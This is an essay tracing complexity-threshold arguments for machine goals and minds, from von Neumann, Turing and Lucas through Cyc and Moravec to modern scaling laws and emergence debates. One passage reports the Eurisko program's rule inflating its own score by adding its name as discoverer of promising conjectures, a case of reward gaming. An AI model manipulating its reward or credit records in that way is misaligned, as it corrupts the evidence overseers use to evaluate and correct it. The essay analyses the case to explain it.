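# The track record of complexity-threshold arguments about machine agency and mind

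## What a complexity-threshold argument claims

A complexity-threshold argument is an argument that once some measure of a machine's size or complexity passes a critical value, the machine will have goals, self-awareness or autonomy, even though nobody designed, trained or selected it to have them. People have made such arguments about computers since the 1940s. As the technology changed, they have counted components, stored facts, connections, and the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In an early example, Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, which sustains a chain reaction only above a critical size. The arguments bear on AI safety because several accounts of how AI could cause serious harm depend on machines pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and a complexity threshold is one possible reason they might.

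### The form of the argument

According to a complexity-threshold argument, once a growing quantity passes a critical value, a new property appears that nobody designed, trained or selected for. Few people dispute that computers have grown, or that some systems behave differently when they are large. The argument depends on the property appearing without design, training or selection. Without that condition, it shows only that engineers can make a large machine do things that a small one cannot, which gives no reason to expect a machine to acquire aims that nobody gave it.

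In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) illustrate the condition with quartz. When enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, the crystal is piezoelectric, meaning that it produces a voltage when squeezed. That property "was never a target of design, learning, or selection". They call such cases "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple interactions among simple parts. They class brains, economies and language models as "knowledge-in" emergence, in which the system extracts facts and rules from a complicated environment and adaptation adjusts each component individually. For example, a language model can write a sonnet after training on a large share of the internet.

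Developers do not, however, aim at each ability separately. They train a model to predict text and find that it can also translate or write code. "Nobody trained it to do that" is then true only in the sense that no one wrote the ability into the training objective. A complexity-threshold argument needs the stronger claim that training played no part, which is false here because the training text contains translations and code, and a model that can produce them predicts that text better. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, researchers on language models have used "emergent" both for sudden jumps in test scores and for abilities that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and neither usage establishes that training played no part.

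### How current systems are made

Most of the modern evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks. The description here follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes.

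In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the data, the model learns to predict text. The result is a "base model". Post-training then turns the base model into something useful, such as an assistant. One method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others, based either on human judgements or on whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. To make an agent, developers add software called scaffolding, which lets the model plan and act over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The agent pursues a goal, which a user often supplies in ordinary language.

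Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size and training. One that Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, fitted has a typical form:

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the answers to test questions, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. The other four symbols are constants that the researchers estimate. The loss falls smoothly as N or D increases. The formula contains no critical value of N or D, so anyone who expects a threshold has to look for it in something other than the loss.

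Similar formulas now cover post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives one for the reward a model earns after reinforcement learning:

$$R = R_{ref} + B\,(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref})$$

Each tenfold increase in the computation spent on reinforcement learning, C<sub>RL</sub>, adds the same amount B to the reward. R<sub>ref</sub> is the reward at a reference level of computation, and both R<sub>ref</sub> and B depend on the model's size and pretraining. The formula predicts success at something developers chose to reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that scaling laws are regularities, not guarantees, and they may fail beyond the range in which researchers have tested them.

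### Sufficient, necessary or enabling

The statement that a property "comes with size" can mean three things, and only the first supports a complexity-threshold argument. The sufficiency claim is that growth in the quantity produces the property by itself. The necessity claim is that no system below the critical value has the property, whatever else it has. The enabling claim is that growth makes the property possible in a system that also has a suitable training objective, data and architecture (the plan by which the network's units connect).

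Memory for obscure facts is a good example of an ability that requires a minimum model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from earlier estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. An institution's founding year cannot be worked out from general principles, and recording it takes about 9 bits even when the era is known. A model with too few parameters therefore has to leave some facts out. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size on them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models showed no statistically significant monthly improvement over older ones of the same size.

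For reasoning and coding, by contrast, the model size needed for a given level of performance has been falling. Xiao and colleagues defined a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A model with 2.4 billion parameters, released in February 2024, matched or beat one with 7 billion released four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months before, although developers may tune small models to the tests, so the practical lag could be longer. Some minimum size for a given level of reasoning presumably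 exists at any one time, but a figure stated in one year is likely to be too high by the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made sudden abilities a research topic, warned that the size at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability" and may fall with better data.

Experiments that vary the other ingredients support the enabling claim. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new concept from a few examples in the input without any change to the weights. The researchers trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. In the test, the characters were new and the labels random, so the network could succeed only by using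 the examples in the sequence. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, learned to do this when the same character tended to recur in clusters in the training data and the data contained many different characters, each of them rare. Transformers trained on data without those features failed. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, failed even when the data had both features and the parameter count was the same. The ability therefore depended on the training data and the architecture even when the parameter count was fixed. These were small models working with images, however, and the result may not hold for large language models.

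A later experiment, reported in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), also varied network size. The networks learned from sentences that fitted two grammatical rules, one based on word order and the other on the nested structure of the sentence. With three layers, most networks learned neither rule properly and scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two. With six layers and the same mixture of data, most runs learned the structural rule and scored 100%, while some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. These runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Greater depth let the networks learn a consistent rule but did not determine which one.

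Evidence that size enables an ability is easy to mistake for evidence that size is sufficient for it. The usual chart plots a score against parameters or training computation, and small models fail where large ones succeed. All the models on the chart have the same architecture and training objective, and they learned from similar text. Because these conditions do not vary, their contribution does not show in the curve, and a reader can conclude that size alone produced the ability. Comparisons between commercial models have the opposite problem, because newer and larger models have usually also had better data and more post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, and less from model size alone.

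Even people who emphasise growth tend to make the enabling claim when they spell out their argument. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, describes neural networks that show new abilities as they absorb data and computation. The strong form of the hypothesis predicts a great deal from growth, but it assumes an objective and an architecture that can grow. It explains new behaviour as the easiest way to do well on the tasks and data. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, adds that growth itself takes careful engineering, which would explain why the field did not discover its benefits immediately, even though making a model bigger is trivial to try.

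### Goals, self-knowledge, consciousness and autonomy

The property in the argument's conclusion also needs a name, because "agency" and "mind" cover several properties. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. Self-knowledge is accurate, usable information that a system has about itself and its situation, such as whether someone is testing it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, which doesn't include choosing one's own ends. Consciousness is subjective experience. The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that being a conscious system feels like something from the inside.

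A coding agent might spend a day translating a large program from one programming language to another. It has a good deal of autonomy and works towards an outcome, but a user chose that outcome. It could do the job without any information about whether the job was real or a test, and we can't tell from this description whether it experiences anything.

Arguments about consciousness are especially prone to treating one property as if it were another. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, on Big Think, describes intelligence as having and achieving goals in a flexible way, and calls it a mistake to assume that consciousness "just comes along for the ride". *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends his view that consciousness depends on being a living organism. If that is right, no amount of computation reaches the threshold. *On the Conflation of Consciousness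 and Cognitive Complexity* (Schleisman and Levin) questions the more basic assumption that consciousness emerges from complex matter. Without some further theory, a rise in ability cannot be treated as a rise in consciousness, though none of this shows that machines cannot be conscious.

### Weak and strong emergence

Defenders of complexity thresholds often appeal to physics, particularly to Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

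Some of Anderson's examples are molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, and it turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The same physical laws govern all three molecules, but a chemist has to describe sugar as having a fixed left- or right-handed form and can ignore handedness for ammonia. No single size marks the change in this series. In Anderson's account, transitions are mathematically sharp only with infinitely many particles, a limit that real matter approaches but never reaches. He also doubted that the way complexity appears in simple physical systems has a useful parallel in biological and cultural ones.

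According to the review *Emergence* (2025), the 2022 paper on emergent abilities defined emergence as quantitative changes that lead to qualitative changes in behaviour, a definition it took from Anderson's article "More Is Different". Krakauer and colleagues object that this definition misses Anderson's point. By "different", he meant the new variables and rules that describe a large system compactly, and these can arise without an abrupt change. Pressure, for example, describes a gas without tracking its molecules.

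Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. His example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Few people reading the rules would guess that patterns called gliders move across the grid, but anyone with enough patience can derive them. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when facts about it cannot be deduced from facts about the parts even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the most developed early version of this idea to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that the properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. Only weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical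 facts fix all the others.

Weak emergence is the relevant kind for goals, self-knowledge and autonomy, because these properties concern what a system does and what information it carries. If they appear in a trained network, the weights, data and training procedure explain them, however hard the explanation is to find. An ability that surprises one researcher may be one that another expected from the training data, so surprise is poor evidence that training had nothing to do with the ability.

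Consciousness may be an exception. Chalmers thinks it is the one clear case of strong emergence, and supposes that special laws of nature connect physical states with experiences. This gives only limited support to a threshold argument, because such laws could tie experience to a particular kind of organisation or to very simple systems, and strong emergence alone does not favour a critical number of parts over either.

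### Five questions for any threshold claim

A claim about a complexity threshold is testable to the extent that it answers five questions:

1. Which quantity has to grow? Parameters, training data and computation often rise together, but they are different things and can have different effects.
2. What is the critical value?
3. By what date will a system reach it?
4. Through what mechanism does the quantity produce the property?
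5. How would anyone measure the property, and tell it apart from the others?

Li's work on factual memory gives reasonably full answers. The quantity is the number of parameters, and the threshold for facts of a given obscurity is the parameter count at which accuracy reaches half its ceiling. The mechanism is storage, with a rough capacity in bits per parameter, and accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions. The work gives no date, since that depends on when someone builds a model of the required size, but it predicts that the required size will not fall as training methods improve. Pretraining rewards factual recall, so this is not an example of a property appearing without being trained for, but new data could still have refuted the claim.

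The claim that a sufficiently large network will one day wake up leaves "large" and "wake up" undefined and offers no mechanism. If a network of any size shows no sign of waking, a believer can always reply that it was too small.

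## Von Neumann, Turing and Lucas on critical complexity, 1948 to 1961

In September 1948, at a symposium in Pasadena, the mathematician John von Neumann described a complexity threshold for machines that build other machines. Machines below it can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. His talk, published as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, outlined the idea, which he developed in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. After von Neumann died, his colleague Arthur Burks edited the lectures from a typescript full of gaps, so some of the wording in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) is Burks's.

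### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann called the quantity that has to pass the threshold "complication" and described it as "the potentiality to do things". An object has a high degree of complication if its purposive operations are intricate, whether or not the object itself is intricate. He admitted the concept was vague and thought nobody could define it properly before studying some examples in detail.

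Von Neumann proposed the threshold to solve a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, if machine A builds machine B, A seems to need a complete description of B as well as the equipment to build it. So A should be more complicated than B, and a line of machines that build machines should become simpler at every step. Von Neumann called this tendency "degenerative". But organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from much simpler ancestors.

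To show that machines could also avoid degeneration, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of parts of about a dozen kinds. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann speak in June 1948. Four of them process signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when stimulated, an organ that joins parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. A chain of girders can serve as a memory in which a joint with a side girder stands for 1 and a joint without one stands for 0. It can hold a coded description of any machine made from these parts. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes machine X.

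The self-reproducing machine has three components. The constructor, A, reads a chain φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes. The copier, B, takes in a chain and produces two identical ones. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. When someone supplies φ(X), the machine works as follows:

1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the copies.
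3. C ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself, or M for short. The process then begins with M and its own description and ends with

$$M + \phi(M) \;\rightarrow\; M + \big(M + \phi(M)\big)$$

The offspring has a description and can reproduce, but the parent has given its own away. Burks adds that the parent could keep a description if B made three copies.

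The argument for degeneration fails here because the constructor, A, does not have to contain a description of what it builds. The description comes from outside and can be as long as necessary without any change to A. There is also no infinite regress, because φ(M) describes only the three components and not itself. B supplies the offspring's chain by copying φ(M) without decoding it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls this double use of the description the fundamental feature of the design.

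Von Neumann based the use of a description on Turing's universal computer of the 1930s, a fixed machine that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. A universal computer also has a minimum complexity, since some machines are too simple to imitate all the others whatever instructions they receive. A machine could instead reproduce without a description, by inspecting itself and copying what it found. Von Neumann thought this harder than copying a description stored as a chain, which runs in only one direction. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been inspected.

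### How a change is inherited

Von Neumann then let the description cover an additional part D, which can be any machine at all:

$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C+D) \;\rightarrow\; (A+B+C+D)+\phi(A+B+C+D)$$

The offspring has a part, D, that its parent lacked. But the parent's description already specified D, so this is not yet growth in complexity, which requires a change in the description.

If an accident alters one element in the part of the chain that describes D, the next machine will have a modified part, D′, in place of D. It will also carry the altered description, so all its descendants will have D′ as well. If the altered element is in the part that describes A, B or C, the next machine will be sterile. Damage to the parent's own constructor, copier or controller usually stops it from reproducing properly. Damage to the parent's own D, with the description intact, is not passed on, because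 the constructor works from the description and not from the parent's body.

If D′ can do more than D, the line of machines has gained complication. The design shows that this is possible, but not that useful changes would happen often enough to accumulate. Von Neumann listed the evolution of more efficient machines from less efficient ones as a separate question, which he thought could not be answered without a clearer definition of "efficiency".

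### Organisation and the number of parts

Von Neumann gave a rough number for his threshold. He thought something like it would hold even if one measured complication by "the crudest possible standard, the number of elementary parts". With one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed the minimum was "in the millions", though he had no good estimate and said the figure depended on the choice of parts. He added that above the critical size, the building of machines by machines can become explosive "if properly arranged".

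That condition matters more than the number of parts. A machine with one faulty element in its controller has as many parts as a working one, but it may fail to start the copier at the right moment and so leave no offspring. Adding a million parts at random would not repair it. Reproduction depends on how the three components work together, since none of them can reproduce alone, and von Neumann remarked that the controller has no creative ability.

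Von Neumann's later version of the machine shows how much the number depends on the choice of parts. It occupies an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its present state and those of its four neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, one machine with its description takes up about 200,000 cells, and a working, somewhat simplified version first ran on a computer in 1995.

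Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pointed out that reproduction by itself can be trivial. If each cell in a grid is either "zero" or "one", and turns to "one" whenever a neighbour is "one", a single "one" cell reproduces itself across the grid, so the critical number of parts for reproduction is one. Burks concluded that von Neumann's result also needed a requirement of minimal complexity. He proposed that the self-reproducing machine should also be a general-purpose computer, which von Neumann's grid allows.

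Von Neumann had noticed a similar problem with growing crystals, which reproduce on any naive definition. He therefore required that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on mutations. This fits the analysis by Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher, who concentrated on von Neumann's account of how complexity grows through evolution. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) treats that growth as a separate problem from how a machine can reproduce at all. Burks's cell solves only the problem of reproduction. The grid's rule copies the cell, which carries no description that could be changed to specify something more capable. On this reading, the threshold is the point at which a machine can build from a description, copy it and pass on changes to it. Burks's example is therefore not an objection to the threshold, but it shows that self-reproduction alone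 is a poor sign that a system has passed it.

Later attempts to make the threshold exact have also moved away from counting parts. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, gave each entity a rank based on what it can generate. They proved that rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, and that an entity can avoid the fall only if its rank meets a threshold. From this they derived the minimum information a specification must contain to keep the entity's descendants from degenerating. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) revives the threshold in a discussion of self-improving AI systems. It notes that von Neumann never clearly defined the threshold, and proposes to measure it by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. Burks's cell would still be a problem for that definition, because its description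 is a single symbol.

### Turing's supercritical minds

Two years after von Neumann's talk, Turing also compared machines below and above a critical point, but he was concerned with their ability to develop ideas. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answered an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer. She held that a machine can do only what people tell it to. Turing replied that someone might "inject" an idea into a machine, which would respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

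His other comparison was with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical", and a single idea may lead them to a theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He thought animal minds were definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

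Turing gave no calculation, but the comparison describes what mathematicians call a branching process. Suppose that each idea produces k further ideas on average. One initial idea then leads to k ideas in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first idea, is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k < 1$$

The total is 2 when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the expected total has no finite limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 ideas on average.

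The threshold at k = 1 is real, but k is only the average number of ideas that each idea leads to. Suppose each idea leads to two others with a probability of 55% and to none otherwise. Then k is 1.1 and the mind is supercritical, yet about 82% of its trains of thought still die out. The expected total number of ideas also rises steeply below the threshold, and is ten times as large at k = 0.99 as at k = 0.9.

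In a real pile, size affects k because neutrons that escape through the surface cannot split any more atoms, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons this way. Turing proposed no similar mechanism for minds. He placed human minds on both sides of the threshold, although human brains are all roughly similar in size, so on his account something besides size must make the difference. The comparison also concerns only how many ideas follow from one, so a supercritical mind could produce endless theories without wanting or experiencing anything.

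Turing followed his analogy with an atomic pile by comparing the mind to an onion. If we peel away each mental function that we can explain mechanically, we may find nothing left at the centre. He wrote that these paragraphs were not convincing arguments and should be called "recitations tending to produce belief".

Turing proposed teaching a machine. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game, his test of whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person, needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at that rate sixty people might fill that much storage in fifty years if they wasted nothing. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try out one child machine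 after another and keep the better ones. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat its last action, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Because rewards and punishments carry little information, the teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

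In Turing's account, the machine needs enough storage, but its abilities come from its initial program and from teaching, in which the teacher decides what to reward. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Surprising behaviour would therefore be normal in a machine that learns, and no critical size is needed to explain it.

### Lucas on machines with minds of their own

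The Oxford philosopher John Lucas discussed the atomic pile at the end of *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Most of the paper argues that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a formula that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true. Lucas held that every machine embodies such a system, and concluded that for every machine there is a truth that a mind can recognise but the machine cannot produce. The argument has met numerous objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

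In the closing pages, Lucas reads Turing as suggesting that "it is only a matter of complexity", which is a stronger claim than Turing made. Lucas replies that this may be so. Although it sounds implausible, he writes, a machine above a certain level of complexity might cease to be predictable, "even in principle", and start "doing things on its own account". It might, in a phrase he finds revealing, "begin to have a mind of its own". It would do so when it was no longer entirely predictable or docile, and did things that people recognised as intelligent rather than as mistakes or random shots, and that nobody had programmed into it.

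Lucas adds that such a system would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", a phrase borrowed from statutes. Its builders would have created a mind, much as parents do, but by wiring together a very complicated system of valves and relays. This follows from how he defines "machine". Mechanism, the view he opposes, holds that one can understand the operation of the whole from the operations of its parts. What each part does must either follow from its construction and initial state or be a random choice among a fixed set of operations. A system that broke this rule would not support mechanism, however engineers had built it.

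The step from "unpredictable" to "not a machine" is the weak point. Consider a system of relays with no random elements. Its next state depends on its present state and its input:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)$$

Adding relays makes the function F more complicated, but it is still a function, and anyone who knows it can work out the next state. The system therefore remains a machine in Lucas's sense at any size. It may still be unpredictable in other ways, even though every step follows from its parts. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. That program was unpredictable only to people who could not read it. Turing also proved, as von Neumann told his Illinois audience, that one cannot construct an automaton that predicts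 the behaviour of every other automaton. Even someone who knows a machine's complete design, and can follow it step by step, has no general method for finding out whether it will ever finish. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. The behaviour of a machine of fixed size can be predicted in principle, though this may take longer than running the machine.

Lucas could mean something stronger, that the system's behaviour would not follow from its parts at all, even one step at a time. This would be strong emergence, and it would require some of the relays to stop behaving like relays. Lucas gives no reason why adding more relays would cause that. Earlier in the paper he insists that a machine corresponds to a formal system however complicated it is, and on that view no amount of additional circuitry would exempt it from Gödel's theorem. His other signs of a mind are intelligent behaviour that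 nobody programmed and a lack of complete docility. A machine taught as Turing proposed could show both without any break with mechanism.

### How testable the claims were

The five questions for a threshold claim show large differences between the three.

| Question | Self-reproducing machines | Supercritical minds | Minds of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | Complication, roughly counted in parts | k, the average number of further ideas per idea | "Complexity", with no definition |
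| What critical value? | A guess: millions of parts | k = 1, with no corresponding size of machine | None |
| By what date? | None | None | None |
| What mechanism? | A description that the machine both follows and copies | Ideas lead to other ideas, but nothing explains what raises k | None |
| How to measure it? | Check whether offspring keep their parents' abilities and inherit changes | Count ideas, with no rule for doing so | Look for intelligent behaviour that nobody programmed or could predict |

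Only von Neumann's claim has a worked-out mechanism, and programmers eventually ran a version of it. But every part of the machine is designed, so it is not an example of a property that appears without design. If a population of such machines later developed something like aims, the likely cause would be selection among inherited changes, which a complexity-threshold argument cannot rely on. The design also could not explain where purpose comes from, because von Neumann defined complication in terms of purposive operations and so already assumed purposes.

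Turing's dated, measurable prediction in the same paper was about the imitation game. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He called the problem mainly one of programming and did not expect storage alone to solve it.

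Von Neumann, Turing and Lucas did not derive goals or consciousness from size. Lucas came closest to saying that complexity could produce a mind, but he offered this as a possibility that he found implausible. He thought the ability to reflect on their own performance without needing an extra part sets conscious beings apart. In his view, a machine could take account of its own performance only by gaining a new part and so becoming a different machine.

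## Predictions from counts of facts, memory and connections, 1966 to 2008

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into a single network, which becomes conscious. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep adding hardware to the computer that runs a lunar colony. The computer wakes up when it has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones. Nobody in either story intends to build a mind. From the 1980s onwards, researchers made predictions from counts of facts, bytes, instructions per second and connections. Several gave dates that have now passed.

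### Cyc and the thresholds of knowledge

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down, one statement at a time. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist by applying if/then rules, explained the plan in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They proposed three hypotheses, each with a threshold, and wrote that crossing each threshold "leads to a qualitative change in emergent intelligence". According to the Knowledge Principle, a program performs well mainly because of the specific facts and rules it has about its subject. The Breadth Hypothesis adds that in unexpected situations the program must fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. The third hypothesis, about method, is that researchers understand intelligence so poorly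 that they should build large programs and let the results surprise them.

For a single task, Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the important point was the "competence threshold", the level of a typical practitioner. Each new piece of knowledge is worth more than the last until a system reaches that level, after which new knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. They thought many useful tasks were so narrow that a system would need only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and that as many again would take it much of the way to complete expertise.

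Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum left 1,284,792, and basic chemical principles left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting a different measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, reduced the list to one. This last reduction depended on what those rules said and on the measurement they made usable, although it looks like a threshold in the number of rules. Adding as many rules about bonds would not have had the same effect.

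Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no "sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure", meaning no new way for a program to decide what to do next. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, analogy and generalisation well enough, so the bottleneck was knowledge. If they were right, researchers could estimate how much work remained by counting facts.

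Expert systems failed abruptly outside their subject. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. To avoid such errors, a system would need the knowledge that nearly everybody has, which Lenat and Feigenbaum put at about a million frames, each a record of information about one concept. They gave three rough estimates. Thirty frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles gives 900,000. Four new long-term memories an hour, over the 200,000 hours they allowed for growing up, gives 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project had reached a similar figure from the number of words people know. They expected the work to take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million, and thought 20 to 50% of the total might be enough.

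Lenat and Feigenbaum's proposed mechanism was that knowledge speeds up learning. Lenat had earlier written two discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, which found interesting ideas for a while and then stopped. The two compared these programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees, much as Turing had compared most minds to an atomic pile below the critical size. They expected that, with enough hand-written knowledge, Cyc would learn faster by reading than from its programmers. After perhaps another decade, it would know as much as people do and then do its own research to learn more. They were less sure of this timetable than of the hypotheses behind it.

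Lenat kept postponing the date of Cyc's switch to reading. In 1990 he expected it by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and know as much as a typical person. According to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, the project had accumulated 30 million rules after 40 years but shown no evidence of general intelligence, having used 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. The totals are not directly comparable, because an assertion is a single statement and a frame holds many, but the project took ten times the labour and four times the money originally estimated.

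Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type questions in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain its reasoning for each patient it chose. But the developers first had to add new information to Cyc and build a new interface. As Liu notes, the company behind Cyc was secretive, so the public record is incomplete. Still, the forecast that Cyc would soon take over its own education failed. The original threshold was much lower than 100 million assertions, though a defender can still say that Cyc's 30 million fall short of that number.

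Eurisko, a much smaller program, came closer than Cyc to behaving as if it had aims of its own. It gave each of its rules a score and used the high-scoring ones more often. Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule the program had written rose almost to the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture. Lenat had not intended this, but his system rewarded rules for discoveries and let them change the records that determined the rewards. Those two features explain the behaviour without appeal to a critical number of rules.

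### What language models learned by reading

Language models learned from text, as Lenat had predicted Cyc would, but without the hand-written foundation he considered indispensable. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that learning would not be an effective way to reach the stage at which learning speeds up. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped for a simple answer.

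They were right that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge. Their further claim, that enough knowledge plus familiar methods of reasoning would produce general intelligence, has held up much less well. Cyc did not achieve this, and a rough comparison with language models makes it unlikely that the reason was a shortage of facts. Li estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters can store 2 to 4 billion bits, or about 70 to 130 bits for each of Cyc's 30 million assertions. Picking out three concepts from a vocabulary of a million takes about 60 bits, so such a model has room for a body of facts comparable to Cyc's. Models of that size can summarise a page that was not in their training data, but Cyc was never able to read unaided.

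The main difference is that a language model acquires facts together with ways of using them as it learns to predict text, whereas Cyc's staff entered the facts and wrote the reasoning methods separately. Larger neural networks did help, but only when trained on a vast amount of text.

### Computers as powerful as a brain

Other forecasters counted hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought easiest to compare with a computer program. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and knew that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina does this for about a million points, ten times a second:

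$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 100,000 and got 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100,000 gigabytes in total. He predicted that cheap machines of this power would appear in the 2020s, and thought human-like robots would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

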